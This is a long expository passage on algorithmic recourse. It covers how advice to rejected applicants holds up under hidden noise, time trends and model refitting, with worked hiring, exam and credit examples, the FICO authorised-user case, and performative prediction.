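Her chance jumps from 44% to 100% in the last row because the advice leaves her exactly on the boundary, where any fresh noise can push her to either side. Part of her one-point gap was also luck, which tends not to last. Even if 99% of the noise were permanent, her chance would be only 48%.

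Two other options avoid this problem. Raising her activity score directly gets her accepted whatever happens to the noise, although it makes her no more skilled. If the employer scores training alone, raising her training by one point guarantees acceptance. The noise then affects only whether she is qualified, which has a probability of 76% if the noise stays the same and 50% if it is fresh. Fresh noise can lead to rejection when the model uses a feature that the person influences but does not control.

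Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Counterfactuals for the Future*, study the same choice for a school deciding which pupils to tutor. The school has no record of family income or parents' encouragement, which both affect test results. They conclude that keeping each pupil's noise works well if the noise is stable enough over time, or if pupils differ enough from one another.

They illustrate this with a simulation in which permanent differences between pupils and yearly fluctuations both have a standard deviation of 5, and every pupil with a negative score gets one extra point from tutoring. They report a score variance of 9.36 after the tutoring, compared with forecasts of 9.61 from keeping the noise and 51.1 from redrawing it. However, with these settings their equations give a true variance of about 48, and forecasts of about 46 and 51 respectively. The true variance is therefore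 about midway between the two forecasts, and the simulation does not favour keeping the noise as strongly as the published figures suggest.

### A fixed part and a variable part

Plečko and colleagues build this middle ground into the definition of a recommended change. They split a person's hidden state u into a fixed part, such as ability or genetics, and a variable part, such as last week's sleep. Their recourse model consists of an ordinary structural causal model, an action, and a distribution P(u* | u) for the hidden state u* after the action, given the state u before it. The best advice is then the cheapest action for which

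P(the model accepts her after the action | her current features) ≥ t,

where t is the required chance of success. The earlier causal recourse of Karimi and colleagues is the special case in which u* always equals u.

They work this out for the student who retakes an exam after attending office hours. The score is

T = X + 2U₁ − U₂ + U₃,

where X is 1 for students who attend office hours and 0 for the others. U₁ is ability, U₂ is stress and U₃ is sleep, each following N(0, 1), and the pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend office hours scored 0. Before the retake her ability stays the same, while stress and sleep take fresh values.

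The hidden part of the score, 2U₁ − U₂ + U₃, has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Only ability carries over to the second attempt, so the covariance between the hidden parts of the two attempts is 4. Since the hidden part was 0 the first time, it follows N(0, 6 − 4²/6) = N(0, 10/3) the second time. With office hours, her new score follows N(1, 10/3), and she has an even chance of passing. The table compares this with other cases.

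| Case | Distribution of the new score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Office hours, all hidden circumstances unchanged | exactly 1 | 100% |
| Office hours, only the first score known | N(1, 10/3) | 50% |
| No office hours, only the first score known | N(0, 10/3) | 29% |
| Office hours, ability known to be 1 | N(3, 2) | 92% |

The last row corrects the paper's probability of 0.76. The paper's calculation includes ability once, but its equation for the score includes it twice. With an ability of 1, the expected score is 1 + 2 = 3, and the chance of reaching the pass mark is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

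The 92% figure can't be given as advice because it depends on the student's ability, which nobody observes. A student who scores 0 may be very able and have had a bad fortnight, or average and have had a normal one. The 50% figure averages over all such students.

### Post-recourse stability

To use these formulas, an organisation has to know how hidden circumstances will behave after people act, which it can't learn from records made before anyone acted. Plečko and colleagues therefore state two conditions, which they call post-recourse stability:

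1. For every variable that the action does not affect, the hidden circumstances stay exactly as they were.
2. For every variable that the action affects, the fixed part stays the same, and the variable part takes a fresh value from the same distribution as before.

They prove that under these conditions each variable keeps its distribution given its causes. That is, if f is the equation for a variable, pa is any fixed value of its causes, and U and U* are its noise before and after the action, then f(pa, U) and f(pa, U*) have the same distribution. This holds because the fixed part of the noise is unchanged and the variable part comes from the same distribution given the fixed part, so U* has the same distribution as U.

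In the hiring example, this means that if everyone raised their training to −0.5, their activity scores would be distributed like those of people who already scored −0.5 on training. The employer has records of such people, so it can forecast the result for the group before anyone acts. The method also requires that no hidden variable affects several features at once, as family wealth did in the earlier example.

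Conditions can change for better or worse between the advice and the action. Applicants often do better the second time they take a standardised test, even though their ability hasn't changed. But retaking an exam can also be more stressful. Plečko and colleagues consider the case where average stress is one point higher before the retake and average sleep one point lower. If every student attended office hours, half would pass under unchanged conditions, but only about 21% would pass under these worse ones. The chance of passing for the student who scored 0 would drop from 50% to 14%.

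The first condition is also strict enough to exclude ordinary events, such as a borrower losing his job during the year it takes him to pay off a credit card.

### Linking before and after

With stability, an organisation can forecast results for a group, but not for one person. Every row in the table of permanent shares satisfies both conditions, yet the applicant's chance ranges from 24% to 100% across the rows. To forecast one applicant's result, the employer also needs to know how closely a person's position after the action is related to her position before it.

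Plečko and colleagues describe a person's position by a quantile, which is the share of people with the same causes who have a lower value. The hiring applicant's activity score is at the 76th percentile among people with a training score of −1. If she takes the course, she has to be at the 76th percentile or higher among people with a training score of −0.5.

The paper links the two quantiles with a copula, a function that describes how two quantities depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed. It uses Frank's copula, which has a single setting, Kendall's τ. At τ = 1 everyone keeps the same quantile, at τ = 0 the new quantile is independent of the old one, and values in between allow some movement.

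To forecast the result of an action, their algorithm works through the affected features in causal order. For each one it does the following:

1. It estimates from past records how the feature is distributed given its causes, and finds the person's quantile.
2. It draws many possible new quantiles from the copula.
3. It converts each new quantile into a feature value, using the new values of the causes.

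The person's estimated chance of success is the share of the resulting profiles that the model accepts. Records from before the action contain no information about τ, so the researchers recommend running the algorithm with several values of τ and comparing the results.

One experiment tested an action on the HELOC data, which covers 10,459 applicants. The experiment selected rejected applicants who had missed payments on more than 30% of their credit lines and were using more than half of their revolving credit limit. The action raised the share of credit lines without missed payments to 85% and cut use of the limit to 20%. The experiment drew 100 possible results per applicant for τ between 0.7 and 1, and the predictions spread out more as τ fell.

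This action would be hard to carry out. Someone with 13 clean credit lines out of 20 would have to open 27 new ones to reach 85%, unless they waited for old missed payments to drop off their record. But in the researchers' causal diagram, the number of credit lines is a cause of that percentage, so the first stability condition requires that number to stay the same.

### Learning from people who have already acted

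An organisation that keeps records of people before and after they act can estimate τ instead of guessing it. Plečko and colleagues call these paired records recourse data. They cover only people the model rejected, since nobody else needs to act, and the method accounts for this selection. It also requires that the decision to act depend only on recorded features, and that for any given features, some but not all rejected people act.

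With these records the organisation can also test whether the copula fits. It finds the τ that fits the records best, simulates new data from the fitted copula, and checks whether the real data deviate from the copula more than the simulated data usually do. A failed test can mean that Frank's copula has the wrong shape, that stability doesn't hold, or that a hidden variable affects several features.

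If stability fails, the organisation can drop the copula and predict each feature's new value from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. Past records about other people no longer show how the feature will be distributed, but a person's old value still helps predict her new one. This has been proved for linear models. If the noise before and after the action has correlation ρ, the error variance with plenty of data is (1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the old values. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 by 81%. The method has one more quantity to estimate, so it is less reliable when few people have acted.

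No real recourse data were available, so the researchers simulated the later records. They fitted equations to a smaller set of HELOC features and made two versions of the data. In the first, Frank's copula with τ = 2/3 linked each person's earlier and later quantiles. In the second, each person's later quantile was a random value between the earlier one and the maximum, so stability failed.

In 100 runs, each with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 paired ones, the test behaved as it should on the first version and usually detected the problem in the second. Another experiment used 10,000 records from the second version, with later records for every rejected applicant, to predict results for 50 new people. Predictions that used the old values were the most accurate, followed by predictions from the new causes alone and then those from the copula.

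These tests show that the methods work on data that match their assumptions. They provide little evidence about how stable real borrowers' circumstances are, because the researchers chose the amount of stability themselves.

### Advice in a world with trends

So far, apart from the more stressful retake, only the action has changed the typical level of the features. Incomes, prices and working hours also change for everyone over time. Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, include time in the cost of an action. On German credit data, they found that a causal model without response times could recommend actions that take too long to be practical. Including time makes the advice easier to follow but doesn't address whether it will still work when the person has finished.

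*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) keeps the scoring model and the relation between features and outcome fixed, and lets the features change over time. Each feature depends on earlier values, other features and independent noise that is drawn again at every step. A person's past therefore affects her future only through her features.

The first result is that nobody can calculate the exact effect of an action on a particular person at a later date unless the noise has zero variance, so advice tailored to the individual can't be optimal in general. In the hiring example, if g is the gap between her activity and training scores next year, the smallest sufficient rise in training is 1 − g/2. With fresh noise, this amount averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so any figure the employer gives her will be too high or too low. The advice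 can still be useful, because she can ask for an amount that works 90% of the time.

The alternative is to base the advice on the average result for people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. De Toni and colleagues prove that this group advice stays optimal for any delay if the process is stationary, meaning that its averages and the covariance between values a given number of steps apart stay constant over time. This result concerns the group's average. Someone whose income is unusually low this year will tend to move back towards the average even if the process is stationary, just as the applicant's lucky gap tends to shrink.

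A trend breaks the result. In their example, a feature keeps a share α of its previous value at each step, while a steadily growing amount is subtracted. The model accepts a person whose expected value is at least 0. With α = 0.5 and a subtraction of 0.1 times the step number, someone who starts at −0.5 needs these increases:

| Steps until the person acts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
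| Increase needed | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.80 |

Advice to add 0.5 works for someone who acts within three steps and fails for anyone slower. A short delay can reduce the required increase, because at first the person's recovery from a low value outweighs the trend. This contradicts the paper's claim that the required increase never falls with delay.

Designers use safety margins to protect advice against changes in the model, but De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, some trend in the person's features invalidates the advice. Their proof uses a trend that, from a certain step onwards, lowers each feature by exactly the amount the person added. It doesn't show that ordinary trends would invalidate advice with an ordinary margin. They also show that for a linear model, the average change in a person's score is limited by how far the model's weights and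 the person's features have moved. If the model is fixed and the features move slowly, the advice loses its validity slowly too.

If someone could set every feature directly, the advice would stay valid because no feature would be left to change over time. But people can usually change only a few features, and often only by adding to the level those features have reached by the time the person acts. Calculating new advice when the person returns does not solve this, because following the new advice also takes time.

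### Planning for a forecast

De Toni and colleagues' method replaces the fixed margin with a forecast. The user states how long the person will take to act. The algorithm then draws 20 future versions of the person from an estimate of how the features develop. It finds the version for which the planned action works worst, adjusts the action to work better for that version while limiting the effort, and repeats until the action works for all 20 or the search stops improving. Someone who doesn't know how long they will take needs a separate calculation for each possible delay.

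The researchers first tested this on two artificial systems with three features each. They simulated 10,000 people from step 0 to step 100, with a linear trend, a seasonal trend or both. They trained a neural network on 8,000 of these people at step 0 and kept it fixed. They then generated advice for 250 of the remaining people whom the network had rejected, and checked whether it still worked at later steps. They repeated this procedure ten times. The time-aware method kept more of its advice valid than methods with fixed margins. Even without a trend, individual advice became less reliable as the noise grew.

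They also added trends to three more realistic datasets. Adult contains census records, COMPAS contains criminal records used to predict reoffending, and Loan is an artificial lending dataset modelled on the German credit data. For these datasets, the method had to learn the equations from the first 50 steps. The table gives the percentage of recommended changes that worked for time-aware advice and for group advice with a fixed margin.

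| Dataset and method | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small margin | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Adult, large margin | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Adult, time-aware | 98 | 95 | 95 | 96 |
| COMPAS, small margin | 100 | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| COMPAS, large margin | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| COMPAS, time-aware | 100 | 100 | 99 | 78 |
| Loan, small margin | 92 | 54 | 54 | 15 |
| Loan, large margin | 78 | 60 | 61 | 39 |
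| Loan, time-aware | 82 | 89 | 84 | 72 |

The forecast made a large difference only on the Loan data, and even there the results at step 100 had a standard deviation of 41 percentage points over the ten runs. On the Adult data, the small margin did just as well. On the COMPAS data, the time-aware method fell behind at step 100, which the researchers attribute to a forecast that underestimated the trend. With a perfect forecast, all the method's advice on COMPAS and Loan worked at every step.

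The time-aware method also tended to recommend different changes. In the Loan data, people could change their income and savings, and the trend affected income. Only the time-aware method recommended changing income. Its advice usually required more effort too, although it required less on the Adult data.

The COMPAS result has little practical meaning because the only feature people could change in the simulation was their number of previous offences, which a real person can't lower by acting differently. The researchers acknowledge that some of their design choices may not reflect how such systems develop in reality.

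### When other applicants change too

Even if the model stays fixed, the cut-off can rise when rejected applicants compete for a limited number of places, as in Jabbari's study. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) follows this competition over repeated rounds. In its example, four people apply for two places, and the lowest successful score is 0.51. The two rejected applicants raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply alongside two newcomers. One newcomer scores higher, so only one place is left for the two who followed the advice.

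The simulation includes several things that the other studies leave out. People may give up, and are more likely to do so after repeated failures or when the advice demands a lot. Each attempted change succeeds with a probability that depends on its size and difficulty. People may also wait up to a set number of rounds before applying again.

One stage of the method learns how to change a person's features to reach a given score. The other learns which score to recommend so that people who reach it within T rounds are accepted. Training rewards two conflicting measures: the share of people following the advice who are then accepted, and the share of people given advice who manage to follow it. Without the second measure, the method could do well in training by recommending changes that almost nobody can make.

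Ceccon and colleagues report that this balances the two measures much better than earlier methods do. As with the previous study's forecasts, the promised validity over T rounds depends on real applicants behaving like simulated ones. The simulation also treats the features as independent, so a rise in salary never increases savings.

### Whether anyone has the data

The remedy for hidden circumstances requires paired records or a guess at τ, and the remedy for trends requires a reliable forecast. The decision-maker may not have this information. De Toni and colleagues say that suitable datasets are "currently not available or hardly obtainable", which is why they couldn't fully test their method on real cases.

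This objection is stronger against researchers than against lenders because, as De Toni and colleagues point out, banks have records of the same people applying again but rarely share them. Even so, those records don't show whether people who finished a course and applied again were more determined than those who didn't, or had an easier year. And no such records exist for a new kind of advice until the first people have followed it.

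An employer can estimate the permanent share s from people who apply two years in a row without changing their training, using the correlation between their gaps in the two years. If s = 0.5, it could tell the applicant that she needs to raise her training by about 1.5 points for a 90% chance, instead of telling her that half a point is enough. This works only if taking the course doesn't change her other circumstances. The estimate would not capture the extra stress of a retake, for example.

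Trends are harder to handle, because old records can't show a trend that hasn't started. The organisation can put an expiry date on its advice, so it only has to forecast up to that date. In the declining example, advice to add 0.5 could be valid for three steps. An expiry date doesn't help someone who needs longer than that to make the change, such as a person starting a four-year degree.

A decision-maker can promise to honour the advice without paired records or a forecast, provided the promise covers everyone who completes the recommended action, however their other features have changed since. If the hiring employer made this promise for half a point of training, the applicant would have a 50% chance of being qualified if her noise stayed the same and a 31% chance if it were drawn again.

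## When following the advice changes the next model

A person who follows the advice and applies again becomes part of the data for the next model. One such person makes no difference, but if an employer advises everyone it rejects, many of its records a year later may describe people who changed to suit the old model. A model trained on those records may reject the profiles that the employer recommended.

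König and colleagues studied whether advice stays valid after people follow it and the model is refitted in their 2025 paper on performative validity. Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the data that the organisation later uses to check or refit the model. The paper assumes that nothing else changes, so there is no recession, trend or new kind of applicant.

### What the refitted model learns from

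The employer's new data mix its original applicants with the rejected applicants as they are after following the advice. If α is the share of original applicants, the mixture is

P(Lₘ = l, Xₘ = x) = α · P(L = l, X = x) + (1 − α) · P(L′ = l, X′ = x | L̂ = 0).

As before, L is the real outcome, L̂ is the old model's decision, and a prime marks a value after the action. The subscript m marks the mixture. The refitted model accepts a profile x if P(Lₘ = 1 | Xₘ = x) is at least t, the same cut-off as before. It is the best possible model for the mixture, the one an employer with unlimited data would arrive at.

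A method of giving advice is performatively valid if the refitted model accepts every profile that the old model accepted, whatever the value of α. The condition covers every α because nobody knows in advance how many people will follow the advice. Performative validity allows any change to the model that doesn't turn an acceptance into a rejection, so it is weaker than performative stability, which requires retraining to reproduce the model exactly.

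At any one profile, the refitted model's estimate is a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − w) · (share qualified among people who did not act) + w · (share qualified among people who acted),

where w is the share of people at that profile who got there by following the advice. For a profile that the old model accepted, the first share is simply the old model's estimate. The new estimate is therefore the same as the old one only if both groups are equally likely to be qualified. König and colleagues state this as a condition on information: once the employer knows someone's current features, knowing whether she acted must add nothing to the prediction of her outcome. The condition is sufficient for performative validity but not necessary. If the people who acted do better than others with the same profile, the estimate rises and the advice still works.

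König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden variable influences several of the others, the condition can fail for only two reasons. Either the action changes an effect feature, or an effect feature influenced the action. The second reason is easy to overlook because it applies even if the advice never mentions the effect feature. If the model used that feature to decide whom to reject, the feature also influenced who received advice.

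### Advice to change an effect

Suppose the employer in the hiring example tells all rejected applicants to raise their activity until their two scores add up to 0, and they all do. The original rule predicts that each of them has a skill of 0 and a 50% chance of being qualified. The table gives their true average skill at three levels of training, with the share who are qualified in brackets.

| Training score | Original rule's prediction | Truth if the noise takes fresh values | Truth if the noise stays the same |
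|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 (50%) | −1 (16%) | −1.11 (12%) |
| 0 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | −0.56 (25%) |
| 1 | 0 (50%) | 1 (84%) | −0.32 (34%) |

With fresh noise, the activity score no longer carries information about people who set it themselves, so their expected skill is just their training score. The refitted model then rejects everyone on the old boundary whose training score is below 0. This applies to about 80% of the applicants the original rule rejected.

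If the noise stays the same, everyone who follows the advice fails. The original rule rejected these people because their scores gave them less than a 50% chance of being qualified, and posting more code doesn't change their skill. Each of them still has less than a 50% chance, so their average chance is also below 50%. König and colleagues prove this in general for advice that changes only effects.

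The value −1.11 is an average over everyone with a training score of −1 whom the employer had rejected. It follows from their combined noise, U_Y + U_E, being below 2, since the original rule would otherwise have accepted them. The applicant from the earlier examples, with an activity score of 0, is better than this average. But the refitted model uses only her new profile, (−1, 1), so it cannot distinguish her from people who started with an activity score of −3.

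The advice also harms people who never received it. A self-taught programmer with a training score of −1 who earned an activity score of 1 through real work has a 50% chance of being qualified. After the refit, the employer rejects her too, because most people with her scores now reached them by following the advice. The same happens if the applicant raises her training by half a point and her activity rises as a result, which takes her to (−0.5, 0.5). Other applicants with a training score of −0.5 have meanwhile raised their activity to 0.5, and their average skill is about −0.79. The model rejects her along with them, although she has become more skilled. Advice to change a cause of skill can therefore fail after retraining if everyone else is advised to change an effect of skill.

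These results use the best possible refitted model, which can treat each profile separately. An ordinary linear regression cannot do that, but it reaches the same verdict by changing its weights. If a third of the data come from people who followed the activity advice and the noise stays the same, the refitted rule is approximately

0.84·x_C + 0.33·x_E − 0.21.

It predicts a skill of −0.73 for the profile (−1, 1), and −0.47 for (−0.5, 0.5).

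A safety margin gives little protection here. The margins calculated earlier raised the applicant's required activity score from 1 to 1.5 or 3. Only 12% of the people who follow such advice from a training score of −1 are qualified, whichever target they aim for. The refitted model rejects everyone with the recommended profile once followers make up about 26% of the people who have it at a target of 1.5, or about 52% at a target of 3. Followers soon reach these shares because hardly anyone with so little training naturally has such a high activity score. If the employer rounds scores to one decimal place, the advice fails at 1.5 once about two in every thousand of the rejected applicants with this training score follow it, and at 3 once fewer than one in a thousand do. The larger margin fails with fewer followers because almost no one has that profile without following the advice. A real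 employer would need a lot of data to notice so few people, but many more would usually follow the advice.

### Advice to change a cause, given because of an effect

König and colleagues constructed another hiring example to show that advice can fail even if it only recommends changing a cause. Half of the applicants have a degree. Applicants also differ in their autonomy, which the employer cannot see and which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without a degree are qualified if theirs is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the others, only the qualified ones are.

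The employer accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so its model works as follows:

| Degree | Active on GitHub | Share qualified | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | reject |
| No | Yes | 100% | accept |
| Yes | Yes | 55% | accept |

The only rejected applicants are those with no degree and no activity. The employer advises them to get a degree, which does help, because it lowers the autonomy they need to qualify. But the advice goes only to people whose autonomy is at most 0.55. Once they have a degree, only those between 0.45 and 0.55 are qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or about 18%, of them.

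Suppose these people make up 20% of the new data. Half of the original applicants have a degree, so the share of qualified people among degree holders becomes

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.43.

This is below the cut-off, so the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree, including the original degree holders. The paper gives 0.484 because its calculation doesn't account for the original applicants without degrees and contains a small arithmetic error, but it reaches the same conclusion. The share of new data needed to tip the decision is only about 7%.

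Knowing that someone acted is informative here because her new profile lacks evidence that was in her old one. Before she had a degree, her lack of activity proved that her autonomy was low. Now that she has one, she is active like everyone else with a degree, so her record no longer shows this. An employer that kept the old profile, as in the forecast that uses both profiles, would still have the evidence.

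An improvement-focused method would recommend the degree or not depending on which version the employer uses. The individual version, which needs the full equations, estimates an 18% chance of success, so it does not recommend the degree to anyone if the employer requires at least 50%. The group version, which needs only a causal diagram, estimates an average chance of 55% for everyone who gets a degree, so it recommends the degree. An organisation is more likely to be able to use the group version.

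König and colleagues conclude that the only general remedy is a model that ignores effect features. In this example, such a model would accept people with a degree and reject the rest. The rejected group would include people with every level of autonomy. If they got a degree, 55% of them would be qualified, so the advice would stay valid. But the model's accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 55%, and autonomous people who are already qualified would need to get a degree to be accepted.

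### When advice about causes is safe

König and colleagues found two sets of conditions under which an employer can keep using effect features, provided its advice changes only causes.

In one case, the noise terms of the outcome and its effects take new values after the action. What the old profile revealed about the noise is then out of date, so we can't infer anything about someone's present outcome from the fact that she acted. The paper's example is a psychiatric patient who asks for a day outside the facility and whose mood depends partly on that day's weather.

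In the other, the noise stays the same, and the equations must let the employer compute a single combined noise value from a person's features. The paper calls this invertible aggregated noise. In the main hiring example, the combined value is the gap between the activity and training scores, U_Y + U_E, which stays the same when someone takes a course. An applicant who moves from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5) has a gap of 1 before and after, so her old profile gives no information about her noise beyond what the new one gives. Someone who was at (−0.5, 0.5) all along also has a gap of 1. Given that gap, the expected value of U_Y is 0.5, so both applicants have an expected skill of 0 and a 50% chance of being qualified, and the refitted model should treat the profile the same way as before.

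The condition holds for every model in which noise is added to a linear equation or multiplies the other terms. The degree example violates it because everyone with a degree has the same activity score, so nobody can infer their autonomy from it.

Neither result covers the case in which one noise term lasts and the other changes. That case seems likely in hiring, since talent lasts and the time people have for posting code varies. Suppose U_Y stays the same, U_E takes a fresh value, and an applicant has a training score of 0 and an activity score of −1. She follows the advice to raise her training to 0.5, and a year later her activity score is −0.5. The gap between her activity and training scores was −1 both times. A single gap of −1 implies an expected U_Y of −0.5, so the original rule predicts a skill of 0 for her new profile. Two such gaps are stronger evidence and imply an expected U_Y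 of −2/3, so her expected skill is about −0.17.

Everyone who reaches a training score of 0.5 by following the advice started with a gap of −1, so only 39% of those who arrive at her profile are qualified. The refitted model rejects them, even though they changed only a cause and all the equations are linear. This failure is milder than the one with activity and easier to repair. If her gap is again −1, another 0.17 points of training would bring her expected skill back to 0, and the gain in skill would be real.

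Performative validity also concerns only the model's decision at a given profile, not a person's chance of reaching that profile. When the noise takes fresh values, the applicant from the earlier examples has a 24% chance of reaching an accepted profile if she raises her training by half a point. The advice is still performatively valid, because the refitted model accepts exactly the profiles that the old one accepted.

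### Simulated refits

König and colleagues tested the three kinds of advice on five artificial datasets and one built from college records. Each had one cause feature and one effect feature. The artificial datasets used linear or curved equations, with noise that was added, multiplied or, in one case, cubed together with the rest of the equation. For the college data, they fitted linear equations to records of students' first-year grades, using a causal diagram from earlier research.

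They trained a model on 100,000 simulated cases and generated advice for 5,000 rejected people, or 1,000 in the college setting. They then calculated what would happen to each person who followed the advice, keeping the noise the same. Next, they split these people in half and refitted the model on new data, one third of which came from the first half after they had acted. They checked whether the refitted model accepted the other half. The table gives the change in the acceptance rate from the original model to the refitted one, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

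| Dataset | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Curved, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Curved, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubed | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The figures for causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse are for the individual versions. The group version of improvement-focused recourse also lost nothing in any dataset.

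In the dataset with curved equations and multiplied noise, people who followed counterfactual explanations were 16 points less likely to be qualified than the original relation between features and outcome implied. The acceptance rate hardly moved, evidently because most of them stayed above the cut-off, so a shift in the data doesn't always make advice fail. The relation also changed in the cubed dataset, but in people's favour. Those who followed the individual version of improvement-focused recourse were on average 21 points more likely to be qualified than others with the same profile had been.

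Improvement-focused advice stayed valid after retraining in all three of the artificial datasets, out of five, that fall outside the theory's guarantee. This is encouraging, but the degree example shows that it doesn't always hold. The experiments also kept all the noise the same, so they didn't test the mixed case in which talent lasts and posting habits change.

The large losses in the other two columns depend on the researchers' deliberate choice to assign a lower cost to changing the effect than to changing the cause, which led counterfactual explanations and causal recourse to recommend changing the effect. The experiments show what happens when these methods give such advice, but not how often they would give it in practice. Every rejected person also followed the advice exactly, and the researchers knew the causal structure. Even in the college setting, no real student acted on the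 advice, and the results after the action came from the fitted equations.

The theory also keeps the cut-off fixed, so performatively valid advice could still fail where people compete for a limited number of places, as in Jabbari's study. In its experiments, giving each person their own target score made the advice more likely to stay valid but harder to follow. A common target usually gave a better trade-off between validity and difficulty at low to medium levels of validity.

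In an earlier set of simulations, the boundary tended to move in the opposite direction, towards the rejected group, so later applicants needed smaller changes. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, ran 50 rounds, each time giving advice to 5% of the rejected people and then retraining the model. The boundary moved this way because the simulation counts everyone who follows the advice as a favourable case. The retrained model therefore learns that people just over the old boundary succeed, and becomes more lenient.

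This makes the advice look safe but shifts the harm to the organisation. In one example from Altmeyer and colleagues, a bank lends to more people, who are less creditworthy on average. In another, a university responds to rising failure rates by no longer giving advice. The earlier proposal to add promised profiles to the training data with the promised label carries the same risk. In König and colleagues' setting, the employer learns the true outcomes and the model becomes stricter. A lender eventually learns who repaid, so its model should become stricter too, but perhaps only after it has made the loans.

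### Rented credit histories

The dummy credit card accounts in the example from Avasarala and colleagues have a real counterpart in the United States. A credit card holder there can name someone else as an authorised user, who may use the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's whole history then appears on that person's credit record, including any from before she was added. According to *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a study by Federal Reserve economists, this arrangement owes much to a rule meant to help married women. Lenders must consider the accounts that a person's spouse allows her to use. Credit records generally don't show which authorised users are spouses, so scoring models traditionally counted all authorised-user accounts like any others.

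An authorised-user account helps predict repayment because the user and the account holder often share money or manage it together. Avery and colleagues found that a scoring model built by Federal Reserve staff predicted repayment slightly better with these accounts than without them, especially for people with little credit history of their own.

In 2007, companies began charging customers a fee to be added as authorised users on strangers' good credit accounts. The stranger received part of the fee, and the customer received neither the card nor the account number. Her credit record improved without any change in her ability to repay.

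To measure the possible gain in credit scores, Avery and colleagues added one account, opened in 1987 and with a perfect payment history, to each of 232,467 real credit records. They measured scores on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives a person's rank in the population. The average gain was 6.9 points, but people whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points on average. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the riskiest group, moved up a category.

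The company behind the FICO score, then called Fair Isaac, responded by announcing that the next version of its model, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. It said the new formula would predict better without them. König and colleagues expect the same to happen to GitHub activity once enough applicants inflate it.

However, the law on spouses' accounts still applied. In July 2008, Fair Isaac (2008) announced that it would restore the accounts and use a new technique to reduce the effect of tampering. It estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reported that being an authorised user could add as much as 400 points under older versions of the score, but would add much less under the revised version. The 400 points must be an extreme case. Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC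 in case against credit repair organization*, describes simulations the company presented in court, in which adding good accounts rarely lifted low scores into the 700s within a short time.

The weight of these accounts has stayed low. In its November 2025 overview of Score 10T, FICO says that the model places less emphasis on authorised-user accounts to limit the risk from rented ones. FICO also says on its consumer website, myFICO, that recent versions count these accounts less than a person's own accounts.

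The case differs from the theory in that the advice came from outside companies, not lenders, and Fair Isaac announced its redesign because it saw the abuse, whereas the employer in the theory simply refits its model to new data. No published figures show how many customers paid for a place on an account and then failed to get a loan under the new formula. But the sequence matches the theory. People changed a feature that didn't affect their ability to repay, and the next version of the model gave it less weight.

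The change also affected people who had never paid anyone. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without any authorised-user accounts, the scores of authorised users fell on average by 0.3 points, but by 5.2 points for those with no more than two accounts of their own. This group includes young people whose parents added them to a card to help them build a credit history, the use that Fair Isaac had described as legitimate.

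## Whether repeated retraining settles down

An organisation that retrains its model once will usually retrain it again, and each new model brings new advice and new responses to that advice. If this loop settles on one model, people can at least find out which changes improve their results under that model. Otherwise, the advice may be wrong after the next retraining.

### Stable and optimal models

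Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe the loop with a function D. For any model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the organisation makes its decisions with θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly θ predicts a case z. Repeated risk minimisation is their name for refitting again and again on the data that the latest model produced:

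θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ).

A performatively stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data that it produces, so retraining on that data reproduces it exactly. A performatively optimal model has the smallest loss when we judge each candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ, and the same equations fit a loan. A borrower's feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts a repayment chance of ½ + θX. The true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. The last term reflects the higher interest rate the bank charges people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

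With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts that 25% of the weaker group will repay, and 25% do. The optimal model predicts 17%, and 23% repay. The optimal model's average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because exaggerated predictions push outcomes towards certainty, which makes them easier to predict. A lender that searched for the optimal model would make smaller errors but leave the weaker group slightly worse off.

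### A one-feature case

The loop can be worked out by hand when a model has one feature. Suppose skill y has mean 0 and variance 1, and an employer sees only x = y + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The employer predicts skill as w·x, and the best weight at the start is ½.

Applicants can raise x without becoming more skilled. If raising it by d costs them d²/(2a) and adds w·d to their score, everyone raises x by a·w. The number a measures how easily people can change the feature. After they respond, the average of x² is 2 + a²w² and the average of x·y is still 1, so the refitted weight is

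new w = 1/(2 + a²w²).

| Refits so far | Weight if a = 2 | Weight if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
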